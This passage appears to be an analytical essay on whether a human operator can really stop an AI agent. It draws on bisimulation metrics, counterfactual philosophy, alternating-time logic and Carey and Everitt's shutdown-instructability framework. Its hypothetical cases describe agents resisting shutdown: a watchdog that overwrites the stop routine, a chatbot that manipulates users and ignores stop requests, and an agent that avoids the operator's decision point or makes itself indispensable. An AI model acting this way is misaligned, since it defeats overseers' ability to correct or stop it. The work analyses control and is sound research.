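Two states are either bisimilar or not, which is awkward for models estimated from data, because their probabilities will hardly ever match exactly. Researchers have therefore developed bisimulation metrics, which measure how far apart two states are and give bisimilar states a distance of zero. They apply these metrics to Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), one purpose of the metrics is to replace a large model with a much smaller one that is "essentially equivalent" for planning.

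In *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2019) gives a simple form of the metric for models without chance. The distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ d(s_a, t_a) ],

where R is the reward and s_a is the state that action a leads to from s. To calculate the distance, we take the difference in reward now, add the discounted distance between the next states, and use the action for which the total is largest. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to states that belong to two different models, as the running states of W and F do.

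Suppose each day is one step, γ is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for a day the agent is running and 0 for a day it is off. Each day the operator either orders a stop or doesn't, and once the agent is off, it stays off. We need two distances.

- **Off in W and running in F.** The rewards differ by 1 today and on every later day, whatever the operator does. The distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so it is 10.
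- **Running in W and running in F.** The rewards are the same today. Without an order, both agents are still running tomorrow, which contributes 0.9d. With an order, the agent is off in W and running in F, which contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The distance satisfies d = max(0.9d, 9), so it is 9.

The distance of 9 between the running states is due entirely to the stop order, which nobody gives. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable total reward in two states can't differ by more than the distance between them. In this example the best totals are equal, because the operator does best never to order a stop and collects a discounted total of 10 in either model. If the reward is instead 1 when the agent is off and 0 when it is running, the distance is still 9, but the best achievable total is 9 in W and 0 in F. The metric therefore distinguishes the models whether or not the operator currently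 has any reason to use the stop.

Castro considers this worst-case comparison desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour but too pessimistic for many other purposes. If a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, never selects the action that makes two states look far apart, he writes, "we should not include it in the computation". His on-policy metric therefore uses only the action that the policy selects. With a deterministic policy π, it is

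d_π(s, t) = |R(s, π(s)) − R(t, π(t))| + γ d_π(s_π(s), t_π(t)).

Castro defines this metric for states within a single model, so we can treat W and F as two unconnected parts of a larger one. If the policy is never to order a stop, the running states of W and F have the same reward today and are both still running tomorrow. The distance d between them satisfies d = 0 + 0.9d, so it is 0. A program that merges states at distance zero would combine these two states into one.

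The merged model still predicts all 1,000 days correctly, but it can no longer be used to answer questions about the stop order. As Castro notes, a decision process with a fixed policy reduces to a Markov chain, which has probabilities for the next state but no actions to choose between.

An occasional stop order does not make much difference. Suppose that the policy orders a stop with probability ε each day. The distance between the running states then satisfies d = 0.9[(1 − ε)d + 10ε], which gives

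d = 9ε / (0.1 + 0.9ε).

If the operator orders a stop once in 1,000 days on average, the distance is only about 0.09, so a program that merged states less than 0.1 apart would still merge W and F. The distance is about 0.83 if the operator orders a stop once in 100 days, and it reaches 9 only if the operator orders one every day.

Castro proves that the on-policy metric bounds the difference in total reward *under the chosen policy*, and W and F don't differ under a policy of never ordering a stop. The metric is therefore correct, but it would be a mistake to use a model simplified this way to judge whether a human could have intervened.

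### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Replacing a world model also causes a problem for any goal that refers to the old model's states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of its environment. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer clear which states achieve the goal.

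De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal between models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a model has a matrix T^x of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also has a matrix A of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

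To find a good φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. (It need not be an exact inverse.) Suppose that we start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, apply action x there and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ,

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about the sensors. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if two probability distributions are the same, and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen according to the other distribution. He adds up the divergences for the sensors and for every action, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

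He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the right-hand end square. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the new end squares to the old end squares, and the squares next to the new ends to the squares next to the old ends. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 in the new model and every other square has 0, as one would expect.

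De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The search also found several different local optima. But even a perfect version of the method could not decide between W and F. Suppose an agent replaces W with F and has a sensor that shows whether it is running. The obvious map sends "running" to "running" and "off" to "off". The models then match perfectly for the sensor and for days without an order. But when a running agent is given an order, it is certain to keep running under F and certain to shut down under the translation from W, so the total divergence is infinite. A search for the smallest total would settle on a blurred translation in which "off" in W partly corresponds to "running" in F.

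The blurred translation is a compromise between the two models' predictions and uses no observation of a stop order. De Blanc's formula takes those predictions as given, even for actions that nobody has tried. If we left the untried order out of the sum, as Castro's on-policy metric does, W and F would match perfectly and the method would detect no disagreement. Either way, the comparison would not show which model is right about the order. De Blanc assumes that the agent already believes the new model is more accurate, so the reasons for that belief must come from outside the comparison.

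He also suggests that we might not need to distinguish uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state within a model. For example, we could combine W and F into one larger model with a hidden state that determines whether a stop order works. The operator's question would then be about the hidden state, and the operator still couldn't answer it by observing days without an order.

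## Is there a fact about what an untried intervention would have done?

Every comparison so far depends on the assumption that either Model W or Model F is right about the stop order, so that on each of the 1,000 quiet days there was a fact about whether the agent would have stopped if ordered to. That assumption needs a defence, because an order that nobody gave had no effects, and it isn't obvious what could make it true or false that the agent would have stopped.

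### The most similar world with an order

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known answer, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways history could go. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) counts the counterfactual "if A had happened, C would have happened" as true if some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

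Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer when a small act would have had large effects. Suppose that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. A world in which he presses it and a minor fault stops the missiles is still much more like our peaceful world than one in which the missiles launch and destroy everything. The stop order raises the same difficulty. The agent ran all day on Tuesday, and a world in which the operator orders a stop but a stray fault blocks the order seems closer to that than a world in which the agent goes silent. The order would therefore apparently have failed even in Model W.

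Lewis replies that the similarity that matters here isn't the kind we judge offhand. He assumes deterministic laws, under which the operator can act differently only if the whole past is different or something breaks the actual laws. He calls such a breach a miracle, and ranks four considerations:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied miracles.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
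3. Avoid even small, local miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things we care about greatly.

Here are his main candidates, adapted to Tuesday in Model W:

| World | What happens | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Order works | A few extra neurons fire, the operator orders a stop, and the agent shuts down. | One small miracle, and a perfect match until just before the order |
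| Different past | The operator orders a stop with no miracle at all. | No perfect match at any time, however far back |
| Order lost | The operator orders a stop, but a second small miracle destroys the signal. | The extra miracle gains only an approximate match, since the log and the operator's memory still differ. |
| Perfect cover-up | The signal vanishes along with every trace of the order. | A perfect match afterwards, but only through a vast and varied miracle |

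In Model W, the order works in the most similar world where the operator gives it, so "if the operator had ordered a stop, the agent would have stopped" is true. In Model F, suppose the order would fail because the operator's login expired on day 40. The same neurons fire and the operator turns to the console, but the console rejects the password. The order would get through only if a further miracle revived the login, so the counterfactual is false.

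The condition of the equipment on Tuesday and the laws of nature together determine what the intervention would have done, and neither depends on anyone having checked. Lewis's small miracle plays much the same role as do(H=0), since both impose the order from outside.

Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that in many ordinary cases the ranking fails to produce the asymmetry Lewis intended, in which later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. But the stop order doesn't need the full ranking. Lewis also describes a simpler recipe that keeps the actual past until shortly before the order, inserts the order with as little change as possible, and lets events follow the actual laws. He rejects it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules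 out by definition oddities like time travel. Neither problem arises for a stop order given on a particular Tuesday.

Keeping the past fixed affects which question we are answering. The operator orders a stop only when the light is red, and on Tuesday it was green. On Lewis's standard reading, supposing an order on Tuesday means supposing that the light stayed green and the operator departed from habit. Someone might instead argue that if there had been an order, the light would have been red and the network perhaps overloaded. Lewis calls this back-tracking and allows it only in special contexts. To ask what an order would have done under a red light, we have to include the red light in the supposition.

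Under Lewis's condition, there is sometimes no fact about what the agent would have done. Suppose the operator could just as easily have sent the order from the console, where it would have worked, as from a phone, where it would not. If the two worlds are equally similar to ours, neither "the agent would have stopped" nor "the agent would have kept running" is true. Specifying the act solves this problem, as with Summer Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw. Both claims are also untrue if the agent's response is a matter of real chance, but there can still be a fact about the probability that it would have stopped, such as six in ten.

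### Two worlds with the same history

So far, the difference between W and F has depended on a particular fact, such as an expired login. Some philosophers think that two worlds could differ in what would have happened even if every event in their histories were the same.

Michael Tooley proposed an example in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* quotes. A world contains ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so 55 kinds of two-particle interaction. Scientists have studied 54 of these and found a separate, unrelated law for each. The last is between X and Y particles, which are placed so that no X ever meets a Y. It seems reasonable to think that some law covers this interaction too. Carroll, in *Nailed to Hume's Cross?*, gives two candidates for that law: X and Y particles destroy each other when they meet, or they bond. Either is consistent with the world's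 complete history. There would then be two possible worlds with the same history, and "if this X had met that Y, they would have bonded" would be true in only one of them.

Carroll's book *Laws of Nature* (1994) contains a second example, which starts from two worlds with different histories. In the first world, it is a law that every X-particle entering a Y-field acquires a property called spin up. In the second, one X-particle enters a Y-field without acquiring it, so there is no such law. Both worlds have a mirror on a swivel near that particle's path. The mirror never turns, but if it had, it would have deflected the particle away from the field. The position of a mirror surely can't create or abolish a law of nature, so even if the mirror had turned, the first world would still have the law and the second would still lack it. But the exception would never have occurred, and the two worlds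 would have had the same history.

Followers of David Hume reply that no such pair exists. On Lewis's version of their view, laws are the general statements in the best summary of everything that ever happens. The best summary is the one that best combines simplicity with strength, which is how much information it contains. Two worlds with the same history have the same best summary and therefore the same laws. Dewar and Weatherall (2026) list this as a tenet that Humeans tend to share.

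Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, explains the summary as a book in which God lists every fact and then shortens the list by adding axioms. An axiom about a meeting that never happens doesn't shorten the list, and if it is independent of the other axioms, it makes the book longer, so it isn't a law. Tooley's two worlds are then one world with two descriptions, and there is no fact about what X and Y would have done. Beebee thinks that Tooley's and Carroll's examples persuade only people who already believe that laws govern events rather than describe them, a belief Humeans reject.

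That reply is a fair answer to Tooley's example but a weaker one to the mirror example. A Humean has to accept that turning a mirror could have made an accidental pattern into a law, which is hard to believe whether or not one thinks laws govern events. Tim Maudlin's argument, also in the Stanford entry, draws on what physicists do. Empty, flat space-time is a solution to the equations of general relativity and also fits a rival theory of gravity, so physicists seem to accept that an empty world could have either set of laws. Humeans answer that this example only makes the absurdity of the opposing view more obvious. Lange (2023) raises a different objection, that if events make the laws what they are, citing the laws to explain events is either circular or no explanation.

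Their opponents have to say what makes one of Tooley's laws true when no event does. David Armstrong's answer is a relation of necessity between properties. But he also holds that every property has instances, so, as Beebee points out, his theory doesn't allow laws about particles and fields that never meet. Carroll suggests that laws are regularities that nature itself causes, rather than coincidences. This explains the notion of a law in terms of causation, which he accepts but a Humean would not. Earman and Roberts (2005) argue that nobody could justifiably believe that something is a law unless the Humean claim is true. Loewer notes in *Humean Supervenience* that the dispute doesn't arise if properties could not exist without the laws they obey.

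### What the operator doesn't know either way

An operator might find the Humean position reassuring. If nobody ever gives the order, perhaps there is no fact about whether it would have worked, and W and F are also the same world described in two ways.

This would follow only if the 1,000-day log were the whole history of the world. Laws summarise every event everywhere, including what currents do in billions of other chips. Beebee allows laws about things that never happen if they follow from a simpler general law. Suppose that many other kinds of particle enter Y-fields and acquire spin up, and that X-particles are sufficiently similar to them. The best summary will then cover all particles in Y-fields, including X-particles, even if no X-particle ever enters one. Likewise, no stop signal has passed through the wires of the operator's console, but a summary that made an exception for those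 wires would be longer and no more informative.

The expired login and the agent's stored program are also part of history, although the log omits them. A Humean and an anti-Humean can therefore agree that there was a fact about what intervening on Tuesday would have done, and that the operator didn't know it.

Humeans and their opponents can also agree about how to use evidence from elsewhere. If 500 other copies of the agent stopped when ordered, that supports a general rule about agents of this kind. A Humean thinks such events help make the laws what they are, while an opponent thinks they are evidence of laws that hold independently of them. The operator can't learn from either view whether this copy still had the same program on Tuesday, or whether the login worked.

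### "Able" as "would succeed if they tried"

If there is a fact about what an order would have done, one might define the operator's power by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the conditional analysis: someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this view, the operator can stop the agent if and only if they would stop it if they tried.

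Philosophers once defined dispositions, such as fragility, in the same way. A thing was fragile if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin showed the problem with this definition by describing a machine he called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but until then the wire is dead. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that the reverse machine could be just a fast circuit-breaker.

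Both versions have counterparts with a stop order:

- **The order removes compliance.** The agent contains a working stop routine, which takes thirty seconds to close everything down. A separate watchdog program monitors the console, and within five seconds of an order it overwrites the routine. The agent is disposed to stop for as long as nobody orders it to.
- **The order creates compliance.** The agent has no stop routine. When someone gives a stop order, a recovery script installs one in time for the agent to obey.

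An engineer who inspected only the agent on Tuesday would get both cases wrong. In one, the engineer would find a stop routine even though an order would have failed, and in the other, no stop routine even though an order would have worked. The conditional analysis is right about the operator's power in both cases and wrong only about what the agent itself is like.

Lewis repairs the account of dispositions by requiring a causal basis. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if it received the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the two together would cause the response. The stimulus and B must be the complete cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned, so that a part the stimulus would supply can't count as already present. In the watchdog case, B is the stop routine. The agent would shut down if it kept this routine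 for thirty seconds after the order, so it is disposed to stop.

With the repair, the operator no longer learns what an order would have done on the actual Tuesday. The repair covers only an order given while the watchdog leaves the routine alone, and that day the watchdog would not have done so. Because B must be intrinsic, the repair also excludes powers that depend on outside help. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to mess with because of his very big brother. The disposition to hurt attackers belongs to the brother. Likewise, if an agent ignores every order but its hosting company would cut the power on request, the operator can stop the agent, but only because of the company's disposition.

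A mask leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material inside a crystal glass can keep the glass from breaking. Suppose the order arrives and the agent's stop routine runs, but the operating system won't close the agent while a backup program is using its files. Adding the condition that the agent keeps its routine makes no difference, because the agent already keeps it. Gundersen (2017) reports in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* that Bird and Choi used masks, along with things that merely mimic a disposition, as objections to Lewis's repair.

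Lewis would include the exception in the description of the stimulus. A poison kills if someone takes it *without its antidote*, and the agent stops if someone orders it to *while no backup is running*. This works for obstacles that people know about, but an overseer can't list the ones nobody has thought of. Saying that the order will work unless something prevents it gives the overseer almost no assurance.

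Some philosophers use dispositions to rescue the conditional analysis. Michael Fara defines an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, so an operator can have the ability to intervene even if a watchdog or a backup would block the order. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would prevent my success and its presence isn't up to me, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to succeed. The usual defence separates general from specific abilities. A tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which also requires a racquet, a ball and an opportunity. This distinction saves the definition, but an operator facing a red light needs the specific ability.

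Romy Jaster's "success view" considers many possible situations instead of only the nearest one. On a simplified version, a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. One blocked order therefore doesn't remove the ability, just as a good golfer who misses one putt is still able to putt. But someone has to choose which situations are relevant. Suppose the order would work under every green light and fail under every red one, and one day in 2,000 is red. The order succeeds 99.95 percent of the time if all days count equally, but never if only red days count.

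### The intervener who never acts

The examples so far assume that the operator can try to intervene. Keith Lehrer imagined a man so horrified by red sweets that he can't bring himself to choose one, although he would take one if he chose to. On the conditional analysis he is able to take a red sweet, which seems wrong. An operator who always freezes at the thought of shutting the agent down is in the same position, even if the equipment works perfectly.

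An outsider can have the same effect without changing what happens. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) describes a man called Black who wants Jones to do something. Black will interfere only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. He might use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

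Suppose Jones is the operator and Black is a manager who wants the agent kept running. If Jones began to favour a stop, Black would change Jones's mind before any order went out. The light stays green for 1,000 days and Black never acts. The equipment works, so in any world where Jones does try to stop the agent, Black must have missed his chance and the agent stops. On the conditional analysis, Jones therefore has the power to stop the agent, even though Black has removed that power.

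The natural fix is to require that the person also be *able* to try. But this explains one ability in terms of another, without saying what being able to try consists in. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues instead require that some "practically available" action would bring success if the person tried it. They don't claim to explain what makes an action available, which is the question in the cases of both Lehrer's man and the operator.

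Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He holds that Jones is fully responsible because Black played no part in what Jones did. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility need not require control, and adds that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree. If so, an operator may be responsible for leaving the agent running even if they had no power to stop it. Proof that the decision was the operator's own would therefore not show that they could have stopped the agent.

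A common reply, set out in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Black needs some early sign of the decision he wants to prevent, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign. This "flicker of freedom" may matter for blame, but an operator who could only have hesitated for a moment still couldn't have stopped the agent.

Overseers usually hope to be in Black's position, with the agent in Jones's. In Model W, an attentive operator leaves the agent alone but would step in if the light turned red. The operator's power is real, even though the 1,000 days go exactly as they would have gone without the operator. Frankfurt can stipulate that Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide and that his measures would succeed. He even suggests a sign Black could read, a twitch that has always come before one decision and never before the other. The operator, by contrast,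 has an untested warning light that has never turned red and an untested order that nobody has ever given.

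## When does an available stop option amount to human control?

A system may always be able to shut down even though no human can make it do so. Suppose the agent in the example can end its own run on any day, and the operator's console can only send it a suggestion. A diagram of the agent has an arrow from "running" to "stopped" for every day, so the formula AG EF stopped, which means that a stop is always reachable, is true. But the agent chooses whether to follow the arrow, and the operator cannot force it to.

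A description of control therefore has to state who makes each choice, which the process notation used earlier left open.

### Whose move is it?

Computer scientists do so by treating the system as a game. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe a system by its states, its players and the moves open to each player in each state. The players' moves together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move after every possible history so far. The formula

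⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped

is true in a state if the human has a strategy that eventually leads to a shutdown, whatever the other players do.

The double brackets can contain any group of players. If they contain everybody, the formula means only that some history reaches a stop, the same as EF stopped. Alur and colleagues call this weaker claim "collaborative possibility", because it may need every player's help. They contrast it with "adversarial possibility", which needs no help from players outside the group. Groups of several but not all players also matter. For example, if a shutdown takes both a code from the operator and a switch at the hosting company, the two can force a stop together but not alone.

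In one of their examples, a train requests entry to a gate, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Once the train has permission, it can enter or give the permission up. Before granting permission, the controller can keep the train out forever by denying every request. After granting it, the controller can't keep the train out, because the next move is the train's. If the train happened to give up its permission every time, a log would show it always outside the gate, including at the moments when the controller had no power to keep it there.

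To find the states from which the human can force a stop, we work backwards from the stopped states:

1. Start with the set of stopped states.
2. Add each state where it is the human's turn and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each state where it is another player's turn and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to add.

Suppose the agent works until it files a report, and the operator then either approves the report or stops the agent. The reporting state enters the set at step 2. If the agent has to file a report after each job, the working state enters at step 3. But if the agent can also start another job without reporting, one of its moves keeps it outside the set, so the working state never enters. The stop button works in both designs, but in the second the agent can avoid ever reaching the state where the operator may press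 it.

### One diagram with two owners

Suppose two systems have the same diagram. Each starts out running, and every day it either keeps running or stops for good. The operator makes that choice in the operator-run system, and the agent makes it in the self-run system. The systems are bisimilar, because ordinary bisimulation compares moves without regard to who makes them. But ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped, which means that the human can ensure the system eventually stops, is true only of the operator-run system.

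Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, define a stricter comparison called alternating bisimulation. It is again a matching game between an attacker and a defender, but each round now has four steps. To compare what the human can do in the two systems:

1. The attacker picks a system and makes the human's choice in it.
2. The defender makes the human's choice in the other system.
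3. The attacker makes everyone else's choices in the defender's system.
4. The defender makes everyone else's choices in the attacker's system.

The attacker wins if the two systems end a round in states that look different. Here the attacker picks the operator-run system and has the operator stop it. In the self-run system the operator has nothing to choose, so the defender can only pass. The attacker then has the agent in the self-run system keep running. The agent in the operator-run system has no choice to make, so the defender can't undo the stop. One system has stopped and the other is running, so the attacker wins after one round.

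If the defender can always keep the states matched, the two systems agree on every formula built from claims about what the human can force. *Alternating Refinement Relations* also gives a less obvious pair of systems, starting with one in which two processes each control one variable. In a variant, one process sets both variables whenever both are false. The processes can jointly produce the same behaviour as before, but one has gained power at the other's expense.

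Engineers often accept a new version of a component if the specification already allowed everything it can do. An agent that refuses every stop order can pass this check, because the specification allowed a history in which the agent works every day. The alternating version of the check also requires that the new component not constrain the other players, so an update that removed the operator's choice would fail.

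Control can depend on when the operator chooses, as well as on having a stop option. Suppose each day the agent moves its work to one of two servers, and the operator can cut the power to one of them. An operator who sees where the agent has gone before choosing can stop it on the first day. If both have to choose at the same moment, no fixed plan is certain to work, since the agent might always be on the other server. The possible histories are the same in both cases. Alur and colleagues give an abstract version, in which a player can keep two variables equal only in the game where that player can respond to the other's move.

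The logic is arguably too demanding when the operator and the agent choose simultaneously. An operator who tossed a coin every day to decide would stop the agent within ten days with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, provided the agent couldn't predict the coin. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped is still false, because it requires a strategy that succeeds in every possible history.

### A winning strategy the operator cannot recognise

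Suppose the console accepts two codes. One shuts the agent down and the other permanently locks the console, but the operator doesn't know which is which. Whichever code is correct, the operator has a strategy that leads to a shutdown, which is to enter that code. But the operator can't tell the two situations apart, so they must do the same thing in both, and neither code works in both.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes two senses of ability. "Objective" ability requires a strategy that works from the actual state, while "subjective" ability requires one that works from every state the players consider possible, so that they know it will work. The operator with two codes has the objective ability to stop the agent but not the subjective one.

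If a wrong code did no harm, the operator could try one and then the other, and would have the subjective ability after all, provided they could remember or see which code they had already tried. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) distinguishes strategies that can use the whole history from memoryless ones. It also lists a third reading of ability, based on common knowledge, which matters for groups. Two people who must turn their keys together may each know the procedure but still hesitate because neither is sure that the other knows it.

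Limited information also makes control much harder to verify. When all players know the current state, a program can check a formula in time proportional to the size of the game. Alur and colleagues show that with partial information no algorithm can decide every case, though a program can decide a special case in exponential time.

The operator in the running example doesn't know whether Model W or Model F is right. If W is right, they have the objective ability to stop the agent. But they lack the subjective ability, because they still consider F possible and the order would fail in F. More evidence could give them the subjective ability without any change to the agent or the console.

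### Could refuse, or would refuse

Model W's equation, S = H, could be true because a relay cuts the agent's power whenever the operator gives the order, or because the agent receives the order and chooses to comply. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped is true only if the operator can guarantee a stop whatever the agent does. It is therefore true with the relay but false with the compliant agent, which could refuse, however unlikely that is.

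The probability P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 1 in both cases, because the agent's policy is held fixed. The probability therefore measures what the agent would do if ordered to stop, while the strategic formula is about what the agent could do. The difference shows up after a bad update to the policy, when the relay still works but the compliant agent may no longer comply.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes a system for which the distinction hardly matters. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. If an agent can disable its own off switch, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. The strategic requirement is safer, and an engineer who can meet it with a relay should do so. Once an agent has ways around every relay, the requirement can't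 be met, and engineers can only hope that the agent's policy doesn't use them.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define control for agents of this kind. Their shutdown problem has five variables in a causal chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides whether to order a stop, which may include influencing that decision. H is the human's request, D₂ the agent's response, S whether the system shuts down, and U the resulting benefit or harm to the human, with 0 as the neutral level. They require three things:

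- **Obedience.** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. An imposed order always leads to shutdown. An agent whose watchdog deletes its stop routine when an order arrives fails, even if the routine is intact until then.
- **Vigilance.** The human orders a stop whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better for them on average than letting the agent continue. They may also order stops that aren't needed.
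- **Caution.** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is the value of U if the system shuts down. Stopping the agent does the human no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that such a policy never leaves the human worse off than neutral on average. If the human's information favours stopping, a vigilant human gives the order and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets the value of a shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would have an average value of at least 0, the neutral level.

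The weak version replaces obedience with obedience on distribution, P(S≠0, H=0) = 0. Every agent satisfies this condition as long as no shutdown order comes. Suppose the days in the running example are all harmless and a shutdown would do no harm. Then the operator is vigilant, the agent is cautious, and even the agent in Model F is weakly shutdown instructable. The proof that the human benefits still holds, because it uses only situations that actually arise. But the operator in Model F does well because no trouble occurs, not because they have any power over the agent.

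Whether an operator is vigilant also depends on the information they have. Suppose trouble occurs on one day in 100 and loses 50 units, an ordinary day is worth 1 unit, and the warning light is stuck on green. Letting the agent run is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units a day on average, compared with 0 units for stopping it. An operator who never orders a stop is therefore vigilant by the definition, even though they miss every case of trouble. If trouble lost 200 units, the average would be −1.01, and the only vigilant course would be to order a stop every day. Vigilance in this sense keeps the human from losing on average, but it doesn't ensure that they hear about each problem.

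### The chatbot that disobeys and pleases

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation to influence whether the person asks it to shut down. It can also ignore a shutdown request, for instance by opening a new chat window.

Suppose half of users want to talk and half don't. A conversation is worth 1 to users who want it and −1 to the others, and a shutdown is worth 0. Users ask for what they want unless they are manipulated, which makes them ask for the opposite. The *respect-obey* policy doesn't manipulate the user and does as they ask. The *manipulate-invert* policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask.

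| Policy | User wants to talk? | Request | Result | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | yes | continue | continues | 1 |
| Respect-obey | no | stop | stops | 0 |
| Manipulate-invert | yes | stop | continues | 1 |
| Manipulate-invert | no | continue | stops | 0 |

Respect-obey and manipulate-invert are both worth 1/2 on average. Under both policies, the chatbot stops exactly when the user would be better off if it stopped, a property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. But only respect-obey is obedient, because under manipulate-invert the chatbot would keep running if an order to stop were imposed.

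The difference matters when a user's wishes change. Suppose users care only about being obeyed, with obedience worth 1 and disobedience −1. Manipulate-invert always does the opposite of what they ask, so their average payoff is −1. If the chatbot always shut down instead, half of them would happen to get what they asked for, and the average would be 0. The manipulative chatbot had served users well only while it was right about what they wanted.

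### What happens if the human changes their mind

This test is the idea behind non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed as a reason to want agents that accept correction. In Carey and Everitt's version, we change what the human values, which also changes how they behave. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, the human is on average at least as well off as if the system had shut down.

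Their Theorem 14 connects this to the earlier definitions. A policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before. Without this restriction the theorem would fail, because a person's new outlook might include no longer paying attention, and obedience doesn't help someone who doesn't give the order they need to give.

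In one direction, the proof resembles the one about benefit. Changing the human's habits can't affect obedience, because do(H=0) overrides those habits. The human is still vigilant, so they do at least as well as they would under a shutdown.

For the other direction, suppose the policy is not obedient. There must then be some situation in which an imposed order might fail. We imagine a human who gives the order in that situation and suffers a loss if the agent ignores it, and we make the loss large enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose a stop order would fail only when the network is overloaded, which the operator can see and which happens on one day in 1,000. An ordinary day is worth 1 and an ignored order costs α. An operator who now wants a stop on overloaded days gets, on average,

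0.999 − 0.001α,

which is less than the 0 from a shutdown if α is more than 999. Under the operator's old habits the order was never given on those days, and the flaw cost nothing.

Carey and Everitt use the theorem to justify such a strict definition. If the agent might disobey even once, including in a situation that never arises under present behaviour, some change of mind would leave the human worse off for not having control, so the weak version isn't enough. This argument depends on allowing losses of any size. If ignoring an order could never lose more than 500 ordinary days are worth, the agent in the last example would be worth at least 0.499 a day and would pass. Also, no physical switch works with probability exactly 1, and Carey and Everitt leave open whether near-perfect vigilance would be safe enough in practice. The theorem therefore gives stronger support for requiring obedience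 in every situation than for requiring a particular level of reliability in each.

Non-obstruction does not require caution, and an agent can exploit this. If an agent runs a city's electricity network and shutting it down would cause a blackout, almost anything it does will be better for people than a shutdown, so it can be non-obstructive by being indispensable. Caution rules this out by requiring that the human can stop the agent without unacceptable harm.

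### A feature of histories or of counterfactuals?

Suppose we want the agent itself to care about people's ability to turn it off. A goal about how things end up, such as having all reports finished by Friday, takes no account of whether anyone could have stopped the agent along the way. Being able to turn it off seems to concern the whole course of events, which suggests a ranking of complete histories:

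- Best: the operator doesn't order a stop.
- Middle: the operator orders a stop and the agent shuts down.
- Worst: the operator orders a stop and the agent keeps running.

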